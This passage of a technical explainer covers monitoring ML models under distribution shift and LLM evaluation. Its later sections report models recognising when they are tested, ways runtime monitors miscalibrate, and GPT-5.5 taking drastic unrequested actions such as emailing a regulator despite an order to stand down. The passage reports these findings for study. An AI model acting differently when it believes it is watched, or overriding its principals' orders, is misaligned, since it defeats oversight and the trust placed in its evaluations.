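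This test can be slow to detect a sudden failure because it averages over the whole deployment. Suppose the error rate is 5% for 90 weeks and then jumps to 25%. Even if each week's error rate were known exactly, the average would take 10 weeks to reach 7%, 2 points above the original rate. After 900 weeks at 5%, it would take 100 weeks. Other sequential tests measure the current risk instead of the average, and would suit a hospital that has to react to a sudden failure.

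### Stretching a few labels

Zhang and colleagues extended this test to settings with few labels and many unlabelled inputs. Another model supplies provisional labels for the unlabelled inputs, and the test uses the true labels to correct for that model's mistakes. Suppose the provisional labels imply an error rate of 8% on 1,500 unlabelled cases. On 100 labelled cases, the error rate is 7% by the provisional labels but 10% by the true ones. The provisional labels therefore understate the error rate by 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 11%.

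This estimate is right on average no matter how bad the provisional labels are. Bad labels only make it less precise, and the method uses past data to set how much to rely on them. However, the labelled cases must be a random sample of the current inputs. If doctors label only the cases that worry them, the correction will be wrong.

In one experiment, the researchers gradually added noise to CIFAR-10 images, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images at each step. The true average risk passed the tolerated level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760 and the labels-only test at about step 800, while a method without any labels raised none. In another experiment, a small language model began receiving questions that were too hard for it, and its risk passed the tolerated level at step 280. The new method raised an alarm at about step 500 and the labels-only test at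 about step 530. When GPT-4.1 supplied the provisional labels, the new method's alarm came at about step 450 on average.

These savings are useful but modest. In the image experiment, the new method still needed about 160 labels after the limit was passed, compared with 200 for the older test. The permitted chance of a false alarm was 25%, and a hospital that insisted on 5% would have to wait longer for an alarm.

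### Disagreement between models

Without labels, an engineer can still look for signs that the model has become unreliable. Many different models could fit the same training data, and Nguyen and colleagues use disagreement among them as such a sign. If the models agree about a new input, the training data probably determine the answer, but if they disagree, at least one of them is wrong.

The monitoring method D3M trains a network whose last layer produces a range of plausible outputs instead of a single one. The engineer takes a batch of held-out inputs, draws many alternative sets of predictions from this range, and records the highest rate at which any set disagrees with the network's main predictions. Repeating this on many held-out batches shows which rates are normal. Once deployed, the monitor calculates the same rate for each batch of new inputs and raises an alarm if it exceeds,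 say, 90% of the rates from the held-out batches. The deployed monitor needs neither labels nor the training data.

The researchers tested D3M on the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, on which classifiers are known to do worse than on the original. Every method in the table was allowed a false alarm rate of 10%.

| Shift detected (Nguyen and colleagues) | 10 photos | 20 photos | 50 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
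| Test on classifier outputs | 7% | 5% | 12% |
| MMD with learned similarity | 24% | 10% | 5% |
| Detectron | 37% | 54% | 83% |
| D3M | 40% | 45% | 74% |

With 50 photos, the two tests for any difference did about as well as guessing, while the two methods based on disagreement did much better. Detectron, the older of these two methods, did slightly better than D3M with larger batches, but it requires keeping the training data and retraining networks during deployment.

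D3M also raised few alarms when a shift was harmless. The researchers trained a model on hospital records from before 2018 to predict whether a patient would die within 14 days, then applied it to later records in half-year blocks, and its performance hardly changed. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on mixtures with other age groups, performance dropped, and D3M and the other methods detected the drop. D3M's results were erratic on a small heart-disease dataset, where its detection rate with 20 patients averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

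The theory behind D3M is weaker than these results. It assumes that the labelling rule stays the same, as any method without labels must. Nguyen and colleagues then state that disagreement and a rise in error are equivalent if disagreement increases from P to Q by at least twice an upper bound on the total variation distance between them. But the probability of any event, including disagreement between the two models, can't change by more than that distance, so the condition is never met when P and Q differ. Disagreement can also increase without a rise in the deployed model's error. If the deployed model is always right, another model may still disagree with it more often on new inputs because the other model makes more errors there. D3M is therefore best seen as a warning that the training data don't settle the answers, a problem that often but not always accompanies a rise in error.

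### When the monitor's assumption fails

Sequential tests rely on assumptions that a deployed system can easily violate. In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) studied forecasting models that keep adjusting to new data. They ran a conformal martingale on the same forecast errors that guided the adjustments. On real data such as weather and electricity records, with no added corruption, it raised at least one alarm in every one of the 135 runs.

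Most of the problem was there even without the adjustments. Suppose that every hour a model forecasts electricity demand for the next 96 hours. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 hours, so one unusual hour affects 96 scores in a row. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, and the martingale counts the same unusual hour many times. Bursts from a camera trap would have the same effect, since two frames with a p-value of 0.01 each are enough to raise the martingale from 1 to 25.

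In a simulation where nothing changed, overlapping labels raised the number of runs with a false alarm from 2 or 3 to 58 or 59 out of 60. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee when the scores were calculated from the true parameters. Han and colleagues also scored the original, unadjusted models on the real data, and the models' errors triggered an alarm in all 45 runs. Adjustment made the dependence worse on the weather data, but the assumption failed even without it.

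Adjustment also hid real changes in the data. After a lasting change, the adjusting model adapted within one forecast period and its errors returned to normal. In one comparison, a sequential detector that monitored the original model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs within 960 steps. The same detector raised no alarms when it monitored the adjusted model's errors. Engineers who want to detect changes in the data should therefore keep an unadjusted copy of the model running for comparison.

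### When the model's decisions change the data

A model can also cause the change that its monitor detects. Suppose a sepsis model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors treat all 100 early and prevent half of the cases. The records then show 20 correct alerts instead of 40, so the model seems much less accurate than before. A risk monitor would raise an alarm, and the alarm would be statistically correct because P(y|x) has changed. But if the hospital retrained the model on these records, the new model would learn that such patients are at low risk and might stop flagging them.

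A bank that monitors its lending rule through repayments can't detect that the rule has started to reject good customers. The bank could accept a small random share of the applicants it would normally refuse and see how many repay. A hospital can't run a similar test by withholding treatment from septic patients. It could at least record which patients were treated because of an alert, and avoid counting every prevented case as a mistake by the model.

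### Monitoring in hospitals and in law

Regular monitoring is still uncommon in medicine. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. They argue that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with statistical tests that have known error rates.

They propose that the hospital test first for a change in the data, then, if there is one, for a loss of performance, and finally look for the groups of patients most affected. Keeping the first two tests separate is sensible, because a change in the data may be harmless. But this order saves labels only if the first test doesn't need them. A first test that uses only inputs would miss a change in the definition of a disease, so the hospital needs some recent labels even when the inputs look stable.

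Dolin and colleagues also recommend testing whether errors have moved from one group of patients to another. Suppose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% for a tenth of patients and rises from 95% to 96.1% for the rest. Overall accuracy stays at 95%, so a test of overall accuracy alone would miss the change. A test that considers patients' characteristics together with whether each prediction was right could detect it.

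One suggestion for reducing the cost of labels is to label only the most informative cases, or to use substitutes such as billing codes. But substitutes can hide problems. A hospital that monitored Epic's sepsis model with the same billing codes Epic had used could have missed the problem that the Michigan study found.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Their training, validation and test data will have to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and take into account the place and setting of use. Providers will also have to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. If a system keeps learning after its release, they will have to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs. The articles setting out these duties don't prescribe a statistical test or a maximum false-alarm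 rate.

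## What counts as in-distribution for a large language model?

The developers of the wildlife classifier could list every photo it learned from and every camera that took one. Large language models learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, and their developers rarely publish a list of their training data. Developers also train these models in several stages, each with its own data.

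In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in documents largely from the web. In instruction tuning, it learns from requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The data in this last stage change as the model changes, because the model writes part of them. A request can be common in one stage and absent from another, so no single distribution P describes everything the model learned from.

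### A definition for each stage

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives each training stage k its own distribution P_k. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) for stage k if it is unlikely under P_k "in some specified sense". It is OOD for the model as a whole if it is OOD for at least one stage that matters for the task.

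Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding request in an unusual format, which may be in-distribution for pretraining but out-of-distribution for instruction tuning. The model may then know how to write the program but fail to follow the request. Training on requests in the same format might fix that, but training on more code from the web wouldn't. A question about yesterday's news poses a different problem, because its wording is ordinary but the answer isn't in any of the training data. Wang and colleagues recommend that the system look up such answers and use a calculator for twenty-digit multiplication.

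They also grade how much outsiders can know about each stage. A distribution is fully observable if a representative sample of it is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset is available, and unobservable if there is no sample at all. The pretraining data of proprietary models are often partially observable or unobservable. An engineer then has no representative sample of P for calibrating a conformal threshold or running a two-sample test. Using last month's requests as the reference would show only whether requests have changed since then, not whether the model ever trained on anything like them.

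The definition doesn't specify how to decide whether a single input is in-distribution. Wang and colleagues mention a density threshold and an estimate of the support as examples, but both have had problems with images. The definition also doesn't specify which training stages matter. If a model did its reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems, a request for a poem is out-of-distribution for that stage, and someone has to judge whether that is a reason for concern.

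### Small models with known training data

Researchers can know P if they train a small model from scratch on text they control. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 25 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple stories written by GPT-4, which they assumed contain no typos. The model read one character at a time, so a typo changed a single character without changing how the model split up the word. They then added typos to other stories, which made those stories OOD by construction.

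Researchers trained sparse autoencoders to see what typos did inside the model. These networks represent a model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. When every word had a typo, representing the sixth layer's activity took nearly 30% more features than it did for clean text.

Suresh and colleagues combined two signs of unfamiliar text into one score, which they call the energy, although it is not the energy score for classifiers:

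F(x) = (reconstruction error) / s + Σ_i z_i · log((1 − p_i) / p_i)

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the training data, z_i is how strongly feature i is active, and p_i is how often it was active in training. A feature that was active in 1% of training examples adds 4.6 to the score per unit of strength, and one that was active in half of them adds nothing. The average score was 527.9 for clean stories and 568.7 for the same stories with typos in half the words. With typos in 20% of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. The score was almost uncorrelated (below 0.09) with two established scores, entropy and Mahalanobis distance. So even when P is known, different scores rank different stories as the most unfamiliar.

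They also added typos to the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and gave it to larger models.

| Accuracy on MMLU (Suresh and colleagues) | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

It is less clear that these drops happened because the questions were OOD. The web is full of typos, so the larger models' pretraining data must have included many of them. Oddly, typos in 5% of words lowered GPT-4o mini's score by about 7 points, but raising the share from 5% to 75% lowered it by only another 6. The experiment shows that typos lower these models' scores, but it can't show how far the questions were from the training data, because nobody outside the companies has seen that data.

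In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used a similar approach to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Their tasks use two operations on short strings of letters. One moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the model must write both the intermediate string and the answer.

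| Test problems (Zhao and colleagues) | Steps and answer all correct |
|---|---|
| Same combinations as in training | 100% |
| New combination of familiar operations | 0.01% |
| One familiar and one new operation | 0% |
| Only new operations | 0% |

Models trained on the two operations in one order and tested on the opposite order got every final answer right but every intermediate step wrong. They still applied the operations in the order used in training, which gives the same final answer for these two operations. Models trained only on four-letter strings failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or removed letters to get back to four.

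Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning works on data close to the training distribution and breaks down under even moderate shifts. They support this with a bound. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R_Q(f) ≤ training error + 2 · TV(P, Q) + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

As stated, the bound can't hold for a model trained on the same n examples, because it has no term for the model's capacity. Suppose a model memorises 10,000 training examples and gets everything else wrong. Its training error is zero, so if P and Q are the same, the bound implies with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most 1.2%. Their conclusion therefore has to rest on the experiments.

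Those experiments are convincing about small models with narrow training data. Zhao and colleagues also found similar trends when they fine-tuned two larger models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter problems. But the conclusion is hard to extend to ordinary requests, because the models quickly learned the new operations when about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data covered them. A corpus taken from much of the web may well contain a similarly small share of examples for many unusual tasks. A large model could therefore handle requests that look very unfamiliar, and nobody could tell whether it had generalised or had seen something similar before. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure how far a test question is from undisclosed training data.

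### Letting models decide what is unfamiliar

Another option is to define OOD data by how models respond to them. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, did this for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They used two older models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to score how well the name of an object fits a photo that contains it. Let S(x, c) be the score for photo x and object c. They treated the pair as a candidate for OOD if

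S(x, c) < T, or S(x, c) < S(x, c′) for some other object c′

where T is a threshold. People then checked samples of the candidates. About 18,000 of the resulting yes-or-no questions concern pairs that both models flagged, and 22,000 concern pairs that only one did.

Ten vision-language models then answered questions such as whether a photo contains a car. Most were 20% to 30% less accurate on the pairs that both scoring models had flagged than on ordinary pairs. They mostly failed by overlooking objects, which would be dangerous in a self-driving car.

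These pairs are probably not OOD in the usual sense. A street photo may show a car, a person and a traffic light, but only one of them can have the highest score, so the ranking rule flags the other two. Photos with several objects are common, presumably in training data too. Lin and colleagues argue that what matters is whether training modelled an object well, and that training puts little weight on objects in the background. They also report that the flagged pairs hardly overlap with the training data of open models, but a new test set drawn from the training distribution could also overlap little with the training set.

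For closed models, their evidence that the data are OOD is the drop in accuracy. But if the data count as OOD because accuracy is lower, being OOD can't also explain the lower accuracy. The benchmark is better seen as a test of objects that are hard to recognise, so it bears more on model scope than on the distribution P. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of three of the models on the hardest pairs by about 10%, which also suggests that the images weren't wholly unfamiliar.

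### Test questions in the training data

A test can also be closer to the training data than real use will be. A random split of a private data set keeps the test items out of training, but benchmarks for language models are often public, so their questions and answers can end up in text that developers later collect for training. Researchers call this contamination. Contamination has the same effect as the near-duplicates in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but outsiders usually can't search the training data for copies.

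Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions were in the training data. If a model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others, it scores 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 60% = 67%. Its accuracy on new questions of the same kind is 60%.

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems that many developers used for comparing models' coding skills. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark and said it had lost its value as a measure of coding ability. The Decoder describes the audit in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% (about 82) had tests that reject correct solutions.

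The faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the two effects don't cancel out. A model may fail a faulty test with a correct solution that differs from the published one, while a model that has seen the published solution can reproduce it and pass. Contamination could therefore help most on problems with faulty tests, where coding skill is least useful, and a ranking based on the total score would partly reflect memorization.

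Contamination can also affect studies of distribution shift. If a model has memorized an exam question word for word, a typo may disrupt its recall rather than its understanding. Suresh and colleagues repeated their typo experiment on a version of MMLU designed to avoid contamination. The models still lost accuracy, but somewhat less than before, so memorization may explain part of the original drop.

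### Telling tests from real use

A test may not resemble real use even if all its questions are new. One way to check is to see whether a classifier can tell the two apart, as "Name That Dataset" did with image collections. The language model itself can be the classifier, labeling a transcript of a conversation or of work on a task as coming from a test or from real use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Needham and colleagues (2025), who collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best of nine models separated tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.83, and up to 0.95 on tasks where the model acts as an agent and uses tools over many steps. Li and colleagues built a newer collection of 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. Each model answered up to five questions about each transcript, such as whether someone needed the output for a real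 task, and the score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The AUROC for 12 models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89.

An AUROC also gives a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two distributions. If that distance is T, then at any threshold, the shares of tests and real transcripts that a model flags can differ by at most T. The largest AUROC possible under this limit is 1 − (1 − T)²/2. Solving for T gives

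T ≥ 1 − √(2 · (1 − AUROC))

An AUROC of 0.76 therefore implies a distance of at least 0.31, and 0.89 implies at least 0.53.

Some of this distance comes from how the researchers put the collections together. About 76% of the test transcripts were chats, compared with 56% of the real ones, so calling every chat a test would give an AUROC of 0.60. The model that wrote a transcript also affected its score, explaining 11.25% of the variation when six models each judged transcripts of real use from all six. Every judge rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The effect remained when Li and colleagues replaced the last few messages with ones written by the judge. They also point out that public transcripts are unlikely to match the traffic of any one company.

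Models sometimes comment on being tested without being asked. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research, which tests AI models and saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests. They also cite the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reports that the rate of such comments rose from 20% to 80% during training. These comments give a lower limit on how often a model distinguishes a test from real use, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Answers to direct questions are closer to an upper limit, but only if the model answers honestly.

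None of this shows that the model behaves differently in tests, just as traces of resizing needn't affect how accurately a classifier identifies animals. But a language model's output can depend on anything in its input, including signs that it is being tested. If its output does depend on those signs, the failure rate in tests is a poor estimate of the failure rate in use, and running more tests won't fix that.

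Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, tried to make simulated tests more realistic. They used Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software while another model is tested. In their version, the simulating model drafts each message several times, revises it using feedback from a copy of the tested model, and keeps the most realistic draft. The tested model then compared pairs of whole transcripts, one simulated and one real, and chose the more realistic one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulation half the time.

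| How often the model chose the simulation (Ahlqvist and colleagues) | Standard | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The revised tests were more realistic but still easy to distinguish from real use. The same model guided the revisions and judged the result, so the gain might be smaller with another judge. The main comparison also used only 20 real conversations, all from a public collection of chats, so part of the remaining gap may come from a difference in subject matter.

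Making the tests more realistic raised measured misbehaviour for three of the models but lowered it for GPT-5.5. In the standard tests, much of GPT-5.5's score came from drastic actions nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. It took them when it had found evidence of wrongdoing, had received a blunt order to stand down and couldn't reach a human. The revised tests never produced that combination. The standard tests may accurately show what GPT-5.5 does in such a situation, but they don't show how often the situation comes up.

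### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can estimate how often a new model will fail in use by testing it on conversations that people had with the previous one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI did this with de-identified ChatGPT conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They picked user messages at random, kept the conversation up to each one and had the new model write the next answer. A language model then checked each answer for a given kind of failure, such as deceiving the user about tool use. The share of answers with that failure was the forecast for the new model, and after its release they measured the actual rate in the same way.

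OpenAI's usual test consists of prompts that had caused failures before. Across several releases of GPT-5 models, the rate of a kind of failure that this test covers rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The new forecasts got the direction of the change right in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of failure. Many rates hardly changed between models, so it was hard to beat the assumption that the previous model's rates would continue. The new forecasts were closer than that assumption for only 11 of the 20, and were not better on average.

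The worst forecast concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses web search as if it were a calculator. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the causes of such errors, Williams and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for GPT-5.4's failure rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's deployment, and r(5.4) for its actual rate in use. The error then splits into two factors:

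r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The factor in the left-hand brackets is the effect of using older conversations, which is a shift in the inputs. The factor on the right comes from differences between the simulation and the real system, for instance in how the tools behave. The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. So for these models, older conversations were a fairly good substitute for newer ones.

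This result covers only part of OpenAI's traffic. The researchers left out, among other things, business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Outsiders can't use private conversations, but they can make rough forecasts from older public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from April 2023 to May 2024. For three recent models, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average. Across five models, 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11. These forecasts are too imprecise to set a limit on acceptable failures, but they can separate common failures from very rare ones.

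The errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to agentic work as for the other kinds. In about 67% of the sampled conversations, the user had written at most two messages, so the data contain few of the long tasks in which these failures occur. A larger sample of similar chats would not fix this, though it would help catch rare failures in ordinary chats. If a failure occurs in 3 of every 100,000 answers, a sample of 100,000 answers has a 95% chance of including at least one instance.

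### Monitors on new kinds of text

The language models that check answers in these studies serve as runtime monitors, and their performance also depends on the text they receive. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their analysis without showing the checking model the tested model's written reasoning, which outsiders usually can't see. The average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error roughly tripled for one kind of failure, hiding uncertainty from the user.

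Instructions that work well for a monitor built on one model may also work poorly on another. To tell tests from real use, Needham and colleagues chose five questions that suited GPT-4.1. Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for other models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.08, compared with choosing questions for each model. One question was among the best for five of six models but no better than guessing for GPT-5.4. An engineer who upgrades the model behind a monitor therefore needs to test the monitor again, even if its instructions and inputs stay the same.

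Thresholds need the same care. *ShutdownMod* (2026) used the average score of two models to separate test transcripts from real ones, and reached an AUROC of 0.942. The scores ranked the transcripts well, but real transcripts scored far too high, averaging 0.807 against 0.966 for tests. If scores run from 0 to 1, at least 61% of the real transcripts must have scored above 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5, which might seem natural, would have mislabelled them. With labelled transcripts of both kinds, *ShutdownMod* could set the threshold at 0.95, which caught 90.0% of the tests and mislabelled 8.2% of the real transcripts. Calibrating on tests alone would not have revealed that real transcripts also scored high.

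Length can also make a threshold unreliable. Suppose a monitor checks each message separately and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of them. If the errors are independent, it raises at least one false alarm in 0.2% of conversations with two messages, but in 18% of agent runs with 200. Monitors that read the whole transcript avoid this problem, but length may still affect their scores. Ahlqvist and colleagues let some simulated tests run longer and selected individual transcripts three to five times as long as the standard ones. For two models, even the most realistic of these did no better than standard tests, and the researchers suggest that length could be the reason. Engineers monitoring long agent runs should therefore calibrate on whole runs of similar length, which are harder to collect and label than short chats.
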